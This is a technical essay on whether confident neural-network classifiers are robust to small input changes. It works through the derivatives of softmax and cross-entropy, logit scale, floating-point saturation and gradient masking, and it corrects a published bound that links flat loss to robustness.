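# Are confident predictions stable? Softmax saturation, flat loss and the robustness of confident classifiers

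## Confidence, flat loss and stable decisions: the terms of the question

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural network classifiers also give each class a probability, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence. A network can give 99.9% to the wrong class, so high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer.

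For more than a decade, researchers have known how to turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Yet many people would expect a prediction at 99.9% to survive a small change to the photograph better than one at 55%, and part of the mathematics supports them. As one probability approaches one, the function that produces the probabilities levels off, and so does the error measure that training minimises. To reconcile this flatness with the effect of the altered photographs, we have to specify exactly what stays stable and over what distance from the original input.

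### From an input to a loss

A typical network has three parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, converts the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. The last linear layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $w$ and produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

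$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph gets the logits 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.705. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. The loss is 0.349 if the photograph shows a cat and 1.349 if it shows a dog.

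Multiplying all three logits by five keeps the order of the classes but raises the probability of "cat" to 0.993. The loss falls to 0.007 if the image is a cat and rises to 5.007 if it is a dog. The common factor is the logit scale. Practitioners more often speak of temperature, the number by which they divide the logits before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.2 has the same effect as a scale of five.

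At the larger scale the softmax is close to saturation, the state in which changing the logits barely changes the top probability. Adding 1 to the cat logit raises the probability of "cat" from 0.705 to 0.867 in the original example, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 after the rescaling. Trained networks are much closer to saturation than this. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy from their outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The median probability of the other nine classes combined was less than one in a million. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median confidence was 0.994.

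### Two margins, and adversarial examples

The logit margin measures how clearly the model favors one class over the others. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) defines it as the largest logit minus the second largest, which gives 1 in the cat example and 5 after the rescaling. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong classes. The two definitions give the same value when the prediction is correct, but the second gives a negative value when the prediction is wrong.

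The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. It is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the top two logits tie. Some researchers measure size by the Euclidean length of the change, others by the largest change to any single pixel. Multiplying the logits by five multiplies the logit margin by five but doesn't change the input margin, so one can't be inferred directly from the other. Still, within a single network the two margins might rank inputs in the same order. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls such a network "margin-consistent". Whether real networks come close to this is an empirical question.

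An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists such inputs under evasion attacks, which target a model after training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why small changes suffice. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. For a 28-by-28 image with an average weight size of 0.1, shifting each pixel this way by 0.25, a quarter of its range, raises the score by almost 20.

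Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, another network misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. High confidence therefore doesn't indicate that an image is unaltered.

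### Flat in the weights, flat in the input

The loss depends on both the weights and the input. Training varies the weights while the photographs stay fixed, whereas an attacker varies the photograph and cannot change the weights. The loss has a separate gradient and Hessian for the weights and for the input. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change. Researchers often summarize curvature by the Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and they call a minimum flat if the curvature there is small. In machine learning, "flat minima" nearly always means flat with respect to the weights, and it is not obvious that this kind of flatness helps against an attacker who can change only the input.

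Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from a case where the two surfaces do meet. In a linear model, enlarging the input by 1% has exactly the same effect on the output as enlarging the weights by 1%:

$$w(x + \delta x) = (w + \delta w)\,x$$

If a linear classifier's loss hardly changes under a small change in the weights, it hardly changes under the equivalent change in the input either. A deep network has a feature extractor between the input and the final layer, so the argument also needs a limit on how far the features can move when the pixels change slightly. A Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input, is such a limit, but a large constant gives only a weak guarantee.

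### A stable loss and a stable decision

"Stable" can mean that the predicted class stays the same for every input change up to some size $\delta$ (decision stability), or that the loss changes little when the input changes a little (loss stability). Walter and colleagues define both, and for loss stability they require that no input change up to size $\delta$ raises the loss by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. They mostly analyze the loss, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and has no useful derivatives.

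A toy classifier shows how the two differ. Let the input be a single number $x$, and let the logits of two classes be $sx$ and 0, where $s$ is the logit scale. The decision boundary is at $x = 0$ whatever the scale. All the inputs that follow belong to the class predicted for positive $x$, and each can change by at most 0.05 in either direction, so the worst case is a shift down by 0.05.

| Input $x$ | Scale $s$ | Confidence | Loss at $x$ | Loss after the shift | Predicted class |
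|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.673 | 0.698 | changes |
| 0.06 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.313 | stays |
| 0.04 | 1000 | almost exactly 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10.0 | changes |

At scale 1, the loss changes by only 0.025 while the class flips, so the loss is stable but the decision is not. At scale 100, the decision holds, but the loss grows more than a hundredfold. Scale 1000 matters most for trained networks. The slope of the loss at $x = 0.04$ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the loss looks perfectly flat near that input. Halfway to the boundary, at $x = 0.02$, the loss is still only two billionths, even though the boundary is no farther away than it was at scale 1.

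A flat loss does protect a confident decision in one sense. A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class, so a correct prediction cannot flip until the loss reaches at least $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If the loss starts near zero and stays below $\ln 2$ everywhere within the distance $\delta$, the decision is stable within $\delta$. Conversely, Walter and colleagues note that with $k$ classes a rise of more than $\ln k$ guarantees a flip. However, derivatives at a single point do not determine how far the region of low loss extends.

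Even a very confident prediction may not be stable. Asante and colleagues prove that for any given margin, loss and steepness, there is a classifier and an input with a larger logit margin, a smaller loss and logits that change more steeply nearby. This existence proof does not show how often training produces such a classifier, and steep logits need not flip a decision. But it rules out any general theorem that infers stability around a point from confidence at that point without a further assumption about the network.

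### Two claims about confidence

Walter and colleagues derive a formula for relative sharpness, a measure of curvature in the last layer's weights, that contains a factor that shrinks to zero as confidence approaches one. They infer from this that highly confident predictions are, at least locally, more robust to input changes than uncertain ones, and that "high-confidence regions may actually promote local stability". This claim concerns the loss near the input, and they conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. They also concede that measures like theirs do not separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the final layer.

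Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples come mainly from a network's uncertainty about its predictions, and study the effect of making predictions less uncertain. For language models, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how much the model's last internal state must change to shift the probabilities of the next word. They expect a sharply peaked prediction to withstand a larger change. But they warn that a high probability does not guarantee a resilient internal state, because the softmax depends only on how the scores compare with each other.

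Walter and colleagues contrast their inference with what they call the common claim, that high confidence is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, but they name nobody who makes it. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) is a clear early statement of this claim. Adversarial examples were already well known to produce confident errors. Galloway and colleagues argued that an overly confident model is also more likely to be vulnerable in the first place. In their view, networks had grown in capacity without enough regularisation (constraints that keep a model simple) while datasets had stayed the same size, so the networks make confident predictions across vast regions of input space where they have no data.

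Galloway and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from images of pure noise. They started from random pixels and adjusted them over 100 steps to raise the probability of a chosen class. The networks ended up assigning 100% probability to each of the ten digits, and to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, for images that mostly look like nothing. This is good evidence of misplaced confidence far from the data, but much weaker evidence about small changes to real photographs. Two of the three networks in each test had been trained on adversarial examples, using a version of adversarial training that Galloway and colleagues regarded as the only uncertified defence that had lived up to its claims. Those networks also reached 100% on noise, so confidence on noise did not distinguish the sturdier networks from the ordinary one.

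In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong, while the adversarially trained ones were less confident.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "overconfident", which means confidence that exceeds accuracy, not simply high confidence. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images into ten groups by the size of the change an attack needed to flip the prediction. Predictions on easily attacked images tended to be more overconfident, but average confidence was higher in the groups that were harder to attack. Neither pattern shows whether raising the confidence would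 move the decision boundary.

### What each kind of evidence could settle

The algebra relating the logits to the softmax and the loss holds for every network, trained or untrained. But how far the logits move when a pixel changes depends on the feature extractor, which the algebra doesn't describe. Formal bounds use a Lipschitz constant to limit that movement, and they are useful only if the constant is small enough.

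A rescaling experiment multiplies a trained network's logits by a positive constant. This changes none of the network's decisions, so it cannot make the network more robust. If the measured robustness changes anyway, the measurement depends on the scale of the logits, so the experiment can expose false robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that for overconfident models, fitting a single temperature on held-out data was enough to significantly reduce the measured robustness.

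A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only have lacked a usable gradient. This is called gradient masking, and saturation can cause it. NIST notes more generally that many defences are considered effective because they have appeared to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. Researchers can also record loss and curvature at each step of an attack, which shows where the loss surface is flat or steep, but only along the attack's path.

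Correlations across inputs, like those of Qin and colleagues, can show whether the inputs a network classifies confidently tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. Testing whether confidence itself affects that distance, the input margin, requires changing confidence during training and then measuring the margins, and it is hard to change confidence alone. In the 71 pairs of networks that Grabinski and colleagues studied, the robust network had been trained on adversarial examples, unlike its ordinary counterpart, and in some pairs the robust network also had extra training data.

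## What the derivatives of softmax and cross-entropy show

The last two steps of a classifier turn logits into probabilities and probabilities into a loss. The derivatives of these two steps have the same form in every network, and they give the exact slope and curvature of the loss at any level of confidence.

### How the probabilities respond to the logits

Take the logarithm of a softmax probability:

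$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Now change one logit, $z_j$, slightly. The term $z_i$ changes only if $i = j$, and then at rate 1. The logarithm of the sum changes at the rate $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$. Multiplying by $p_i$ converts the rate for $\ln p_i$ into the rate for $p_i$ itself:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix of these derivatives, called the Jacobian of the softmax, is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and $pp^\top$ contains all their pairwise products.

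In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and −1, raising the cat logit raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.208 per unit. The probability of "dog" falls at a rate of 0.183 and that of "truck" at 0.025, since the three must add up to one. Multiplying the logits by five reduces the rate for "cat" to 0.0066, about a thirtieth of its earlier value.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that the same matrix is a covariance matrix. It describes how much the results vary when classes are drawn at random with probabilities $p$. When one class has nearly all the probability, almost every draw gives that class, so both the variance and the Jacobian are close to zero.

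The softmax's sensitivity is also limited at every confidence level. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that a change in the logits moves the vector of probabilities by at most half the size of that change, and that no smaller constant works. This holds for all the usual measures of size, including Euclidean length and the largest single entry. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1. With a logit scale of $s$, the limit becomes $s/2$. The softmax comes close to the limit only when a class has a probability near 0.5. Nair also perturbed the logits of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 25,000 images, and the ratio of probability change to logit change stayed well below one half.

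### Slope and curvature of the loss

For an input whose true class is $t$, the cross-entropy is $-\ln p_t$, or $-z_t + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$ for a wrong class and $p_j - 1$ for the true one. If $y$ stands for a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_z L = p - y$$

In the example, the gradient is about (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035) if the photograph shows a cat and (0.705, −0.741, 0.035) if it shows a dog. Each entry is the predicted probability of one class minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

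Since $y$ is constant, differentiating the gradient $p - y$ gives the Jacobian of $p$. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits is therefore $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the matrix from the previous step. This matrix does not depend on the label, which matters when the prediction is wrong.

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the true class. The gradient is $(p - 1,\ 1 - p)$, and the trace of the Hessian is $2p(1-p)$.

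| Probability of the true class, $p$ | Logit margin | Slope, $1 - p$ | Curvature, $2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001998 |

For a correct prediction, the slope and curvature both fall exponentially as the logit margin grows. Above a probability of 0.9, every additional 2.3 units of margin divide the slope by about ten and the curvature by nearly as much.

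The curvature column is the basis of the inference by Walter and colleagues that confident predictions are locally more stable. They differentiate with respect to the last layer's weights instead of the logits and obtain

$$(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top) \otimes \phi\phi^\top$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the left matrix multiplies a whole copy of the right one, which contains the products of the features. The trace is the squared length of the feature vector times the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$ over the classes. Multiplying the trace by the squared weight norm gives relative sharpness. Walter and colleagues also show that in networks made of linear, convolutional and batch-normalisation layers with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero), the curvature in earlier layers comes entirely from the output, so if it is zero at the logits, it is zero in every earlier layer.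 They note that this fails for transformers, whose attention layers can add curvature.

### From the logits back to the pixels

An attacker changes pixels and reaches the logits only through the network. Let $J(x)$ be the network's own Jacobian, with one row per class, recording how fast that class's logit changes with each pixel. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^\top (p - y)$$

The input gradient of the loss can therefore be small either because the logits respond weakly to the pixels or because $p - y$ is close to zero. Only the first makes the decision hard to change.

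With two classes and a correct prediction, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input is $1 - p$ times the steepness of the logit margin, which is the margin's maximum rate of change as the input changes. Suppose two networks classify the same image correctly. Network A has a steepness of 1 and gives the true class a probability of 0.999, while network B has a steepness of 1,000 and gives it 0.999999. Both have a loss gradient of about 0.001, so they appear equally sensitive by that measure. Their logit margins are 6.9 and 13.8. If the margins fall linearly, an attacker needs an input change of size 6.9 to flip network A's prediction but only 0.0138 to flip network B's, which is 500 times smaller even though B is more confident.

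With more than two classes, the gradient separates in a similar way:

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_t)\left[\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_t\right]$$

The fractions inside the bracket are the wrong classes' shares of the remaining probability, and they always add up to one. As confidence rises, the factor in front goes to zero, but the bracket need not shrink. The bracket determines the direction of the gradient, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. The method therefore takes the same step whether an entry is one billionth or one, as long as the computer can represent the smaller value.

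Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the same chain rule to explain why an attack on the cross-entropy can fail. When the true class's probability is near one, every term of the gradient is near zero. They add that multiplying the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this.

### One input at three logit scales

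We can calculate the effect of that constant exactly by extending the earlier toy classifier from one number to many pixels. The model is linear, with logits $s\,w^\top x$ and 0, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1, so the decision boundary is where $w^\top x = 0$. For a correctly classified input at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, the logit margin is $0.1s$, the loss gradient with respect to the input has size $s(1-p)$, and the curvature of the loss in the direction of $w$ is $s^2p(1-p)$.

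| Logit scale $s$ | Confidence $p$ | Loss gradient | Loss curvature | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 2.69 | 19.7 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 0.454 | 0.1 |

Raising the scale from 1 to 10 makes the model more confident, but it also makes the gradient nearly six times larger and the curvature almost eighty times larger. This happens because rescaling multiplies the network's Jacobian by $s$, while $1-p$ falls slowly at first and exponentially only later. At scale 100 the gradient is tiny, but the curvature is still higher than at scale 1.

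Let $m$ be the logit margin and $d$ the distance, so that the scale is $s = m/d$. The gradient equals $m(1-p)/d$. Setting its derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $e^m(m-1) = 1$, so the gradient peaks at $m \approx 1.28$, or a confidence of about 0.78. The curvature equals $m^2p(1-p)/d^2$ and peaks where $m\,(2p-1) = 2$, at $m \approx 2.40$ and a confidence of about 0.92. Neither condition depends on $d$, so the peaks occur at the same confidence for every input. At a distance of 0.1, they occur at scales of about 13 and 24. At this distance, the gradient falls back to its value at scale 1 only when confidence reaches about 0.99, and the curvature only at about 0.99998.

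This rise and fall does not appear in the earlier table, where slope and curvature only decline, because the table leaves out the network's Jacobian, which rescaling enlarges. A prediction can also become more confident because the input lies farther from the boundary at a fixed scale, and then the loss gradient does decline steadily. Starting from scale 10 and distance 0.1, doubling either the distance or the scale raises the confidence from 0.731 to 0.881. Doubling the distance lowers the gradient to 1.19 and doubles the change needed to flip the decision, while doubling the scale gives a gradient of 2.38 and leaves the required change at 0.1. The two cases cannot be told apart from the confidence alone. The claim that sharpness falls as confidence rises likewise requires fixed weights, because relative sharpness contains the squared weight norm and so also rises before it falls when the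 last layer's weights grow.

Training can push a network well past both peaks. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the loss on every example. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues studied small networks learning tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, the gradients aligned strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits.

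Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where this growth stops on a similar task. The common optimiser Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so even tiny gradients produce full-sized steps. Weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) can balance the growth only when the gradients become small compared with $\epsilon$, a constant in that division. The margin then settles near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which is 18.4 for the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. At that margin, the true class's probability is within about $10^{-8}$ of 1. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

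### Confidently right and confidently wrong

The Hessian does not contain the label, but the gradient does. For two classes, the loss measured against the true label behaves as follows.

| Probability of the true class | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The last row is a confident mistake. It has the same curvature as the confident correct prediction, but its slope is 999 times larger and close to the maximum of 1. The loss there is almost linear in the logits, rising by nearly one unit for each unit added to the wrong class's logit, so its curvature is close to zero even though its slope is steep. In the linear model at scale 100, an input 0.1 from the decision boundary on the wrong side has a loss gradient of almost 100, about 22,000 times the gradient at the same distance on the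 right side.

A real image shows the same combination. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two CIFAR-100 photographs that a trained network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The first prediction was correct, but the second was wrong, with the true class ranked only 27th. The classes ranked 2nd to 27th shared about 0.002 of the probability at most, so the true class had less than one ten-thousandth. From these figures, the loss for the true label was above 9 and the slope for its logit was above 0.9999 in size, while the trace of the Hessian was only about 0.004. The two images' logits differed much more than their confidences. The logarithm of the logits' summed exponentials, which measures their overall height, was 32.49 for the correctly classified image and 14.08 for the other.

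When the loss for a confident wrong prediction is measured against the predicted label instead of the true one, the loss, slope and curvature are all close to zero, as in the first row of the table. This matches Walter and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as lying in flat valleys where the gradients nearly vanish. When the loss is measured against the true label, only the curvature with respect to the logits has to be close to zero. The input gradient can be small only if the network's Jacobian is small there or its contributions cancel. In a network with smooth activation functions, even the curvature with respect to the input may not vanish, because the chain rule adds the curvature of each logit multiplied by its entry in $p - y$, and two of those entries are near 1 in size.

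Low curvature alone therefore cannot limit how much the loss rises. Opazo explains this with a Taylor expansion. A small step of length $\rho$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\rho$ times the slope, while the curvature contributes in proportion to $\rho^2$. Unless the slope is zero, its contribution is larger than the curvature's for a short enough step.

At a training minimum, the slopes of the loss average to zero over the training set, but the slopes at individual examples can still be nonzero. Opazo gives an example with three training points at the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. For the logit of class 1, the slope is −1/3 at each point labelled 1 and +2/3 at the point labelled 0, and these add up to zero. Taken alone, an example with nonzero features has a cross-entropy with no finite minimum, because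 a larger margin always lowers it.

### When a probability rounds to exactly one

In exact arithmetic, no softmax probability reaches one, however large the logit scale. *SOAR* (2020), a paper on training networks with a penalty against adversarial examples, describes a hypothetical model with 100% confidence on every input. Its loss would be zero wherever the model is right and infinite wherever it is wrong, so the gradient would be zero or undefined and an attacker could not use it. Rounding on a computer can produce that zero gradient at finite logits.

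A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits. The next such number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, and the computer rounds a result back to 1 if it lies less than half a step above it. To avoid enormous exponentials, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the others. With two classes and a logit margin of $m$, the top probability is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

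In 32-bit arithmetic, once the margin $m$ exceeds $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is too small to change the 1 in the denominator. For a correct prediction, the computed probability is then exactly 1, so the loss and the true class's entry in the gradient, $p - 1$, are both exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this "Softmax Collapse". Barron and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, and at 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. The CIFAR-10 network described in *ADS-C* typically assigned less than a millionth of the probability to the other classes, so its typical margin was at least 13.8. That lower bound is just below the 32-bit threshold and far above the one for bfloat16.

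In the linear model, the input 0.1 from the decision boundary crosses the 32-bit threshold at a scale of about 167. Only the true class's logit depends on the input in this model, so the computed input gradient becomes exactly zero, even though the boundary is still 0.1 away.

In most networks the other logits depend on the input too, and their gradient entries stay nonzero at larger margins than the true class's entry does. The entry for a wrong class is its probability, which is near zero, where floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced than they are near one. According to Barron and colleagues, these entries remain positive in 32-bit arithmetic up to a margin of about 88. Between margins of 16.6 and 88, the computed gradient is therefore nonzero but incomplete. It still contains the directions that raise the wrong logits, but not the direction that lowers the true one. *Grokking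 or Glitching?* (2026) works out the effect on training. The gradients for the different classes' weights should add up to zero, but they instead add up to the feature vector times the total probability of the wrong classes.

Beyond that range the small exponentials become zero, which is called underflow. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives limits of 16.6 for 16-bit, 103.3 for 32-bit and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. The 32-bit limit is higher than 88 because it includes extremely small numbers that the format stores with reduced precision. Some hardware replaces these numbers with zero. The 16-bit underflow limit and the margin at which a 32-bit probability rounds to one are both $24 \ln 2$, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

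*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained in the ordinary way, with no defence against attacks. The networks decide whether a bubble on a ballot has been filled in. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and the gradient was exactly zero. For a similar-looking bubble with a margin of 36.6, the gradient was not zero. By the thresholds of Barron and colleagues, the top probability for both bubbles would round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The second bubble's remaining gradient comes from the wrong class's probability, which is $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$.

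Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, had a zero gradient on all 1,000 bubbles tested at the first step of a standard gradient attack. A smaller network trained on the same data had a zero gradient on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the 500 empty ones. Its average confidence on the empty bubbles also printed as 1.0, but the other class still had an average probability of about $10^{-21}$, which was large enough to give a nonzero gradient.

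The rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Barron and colleagues replace $1/(1+e^{-m}) - 1$ with the algebraically equal $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which never subtracts 1 from a number close to 1. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, standard libraries return zero for both the loss and the true class's gradient entry, but with the rewritten formula both are about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ in magnitude.

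## Formal bounds from flatness to robustness

The slope and curvature of the loss at an input describe the loss only at that input, but a robustness guarantee has to cover every input within some distance. It therefore needs an upper limit on how much the loss can rise within that distance. Walter and colleagues derive such a limit from relative sharpness, and their claim that confident predictions are locally more robust follows from it.

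### Relative sharpness

The plain trace of the Hessian is a poor measure of flatness, because two sets of weights can define the same classifier and still have different traces. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction as it was but changes the trace. The squared weight norm in relative sharpness corrects for this. For the last layer, the cross-entropy loss and a single example, Walter and colleagues obtain

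$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\; \|\phi(x)\|^2$$

The three factors are the size of the weights, the uncertainty of the prediction and the size of the features. In the cat example, multiplying the logits by five cuts the uncertainty factor from 0.434 to 0.013. But if the larger logits come from weights five times as large, the weight factor grows 25-fold, so $\kappa$ falls by only about a quarter.

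### From an input change to a bound on the loss

The derivation first translates a change in the pixels into a change in the features. Suppose an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $\xi$, a distance of at most $\delta$, and suppose the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$. The features then move by at most $L\delta$. If the feature vector has length at least $r$, the change is at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of that length. Walter and colleagues write this as

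$$\phi(\xi) = \phi(x) + \Delta A\,\phi(x), \qquad \Delta \le \frac{L\delta}{r}$$

where the orthogonal matrix $A$ turns the original feature vector into the direction of the change. With $L = 10$, $r = 5$ and an input change of 0.01, for example, $\Delta$ is at most 0.02.

Because the last layer is linear, the same change can be moved from the features to the weights:

$$w\,(\phi(x) + \Delta A\,\phi(x)) = (w + \Delta wA)\,\phi(x)$$

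The altered image with the original weights gives exactly the same logits as the original image with altered weights. This extends the identity for linear models to deep networks, but introduces the additional quantities $L$ and $r$.

The loss now depends on a small change in the weights, so a Taylor expansion applies:

$$\ell(\xi) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w \ell\| \;+\; \frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\kappa \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

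The weight change $\Delta wA$ has length $\Delta\|w\|$. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues here, so the curvature in any direction is at most its trace. Multiplying the squared length by the trace gives $\Delta^2\kappa$, which is why the middle term contains relative sharpness.

Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which removes the gradient term. They bound the remainder through the third derivatives, assuming that inputs have length at most 1. For $k$ classes and $m$ features, the result is

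$$\ell(\xi) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,kmL^6$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerance $\epsilon$ and solving for $\delta$ gives a radius within which the loss should rise by no more than $\epsilon$. When the first term dominates, the radius is about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\epsilon/\kappa}$, so dividing $\kappa$ by four doubles it. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the cubic term remains, and the radius levels off at

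$$\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\epsilon}{km}\right)^{1/3}$$

Walter and colleagues swap the coefficients of the quadratic and cubic terms when deriving their general formula for the radius, so it is safer to work from the inequality.

For inputs of length up to 1, with ten classes, 512 features, $L = 10$, $r = 5$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the ceiling is about 0.004. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee. They also note that Lipschitz constants valid for the whole input space tend to be too coarse to be meaningful, while accurate local ones take too much computation.

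### Why the claim is only local

Even a perfectly flat loss at $x$ guarantees robustness over only a limited distance, which is one reason Walter and colleagues claim local and not global robustness. Consistent with this limit, they found that scaling up the last layer's weights widened the flat region around each input but left the adversarial examples in place, and that attacks that crossed the decision boundary ended in regions that were also flat. They conclude that robustness over a wider range would require the loss to curve sharply away from the region where real data lie.

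A confident prediction has small $\kappa$, which limits the rise in the loss over a short distance. But this limit depends on dropping the gradient term.

### A minimum of the average loss

Opazo objects that the gradient term cannot be dropped, because individual examples can have nonzero gradients even when the average loss over the dataset is at its minimum. In his example, three training points share the same input, but two are labelled 1 and one is labelled 0. The proposition that states the radius assumes only that the average loss is at a minimum, yet it applies the single-example inequality to every example in the dataset.

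The same three points give a counterexample to the bound. Let the input be $x = 1$, the only feature be $x$ itself, and the logits of the two classes be 0 and $\beta x$. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, so $\beta = \ln 2$.

Moving the input of one of the points labelled 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from $\ln(1 + 2^{-1})$ to $\ln(1 + 2^{-0.99})$, an increase of 0.00232. In the published expression, the squared weight norm is $(\ln 2)^2 = 0.480$, the uncertainty factor is $2 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = 0.444$ and the squared feature is 1, so $\kappa = 0.2135$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $r = 0.99$, the quadratic term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is smaller than a millionth. The increase in loss is therefore more than 210 times the bound from that expression.

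The missing gradient term accounts for nearly all of the difference. The loss changes with $x$ at a rate of $\tfrac13 \ln 2 = 0.231$ per unit, so the term contributes 0.00231 for a step of 0.01.

The error also makes the certified radius too large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published expression gives a radius of 0.0299, but the change in loss exceeds the tolerance after a step of about 0.0004. The proposition's guarantee of loss stability therefore fails in this example. The predicted class still doesn't change, because every positive $x$ gives class 1 the higher probability.

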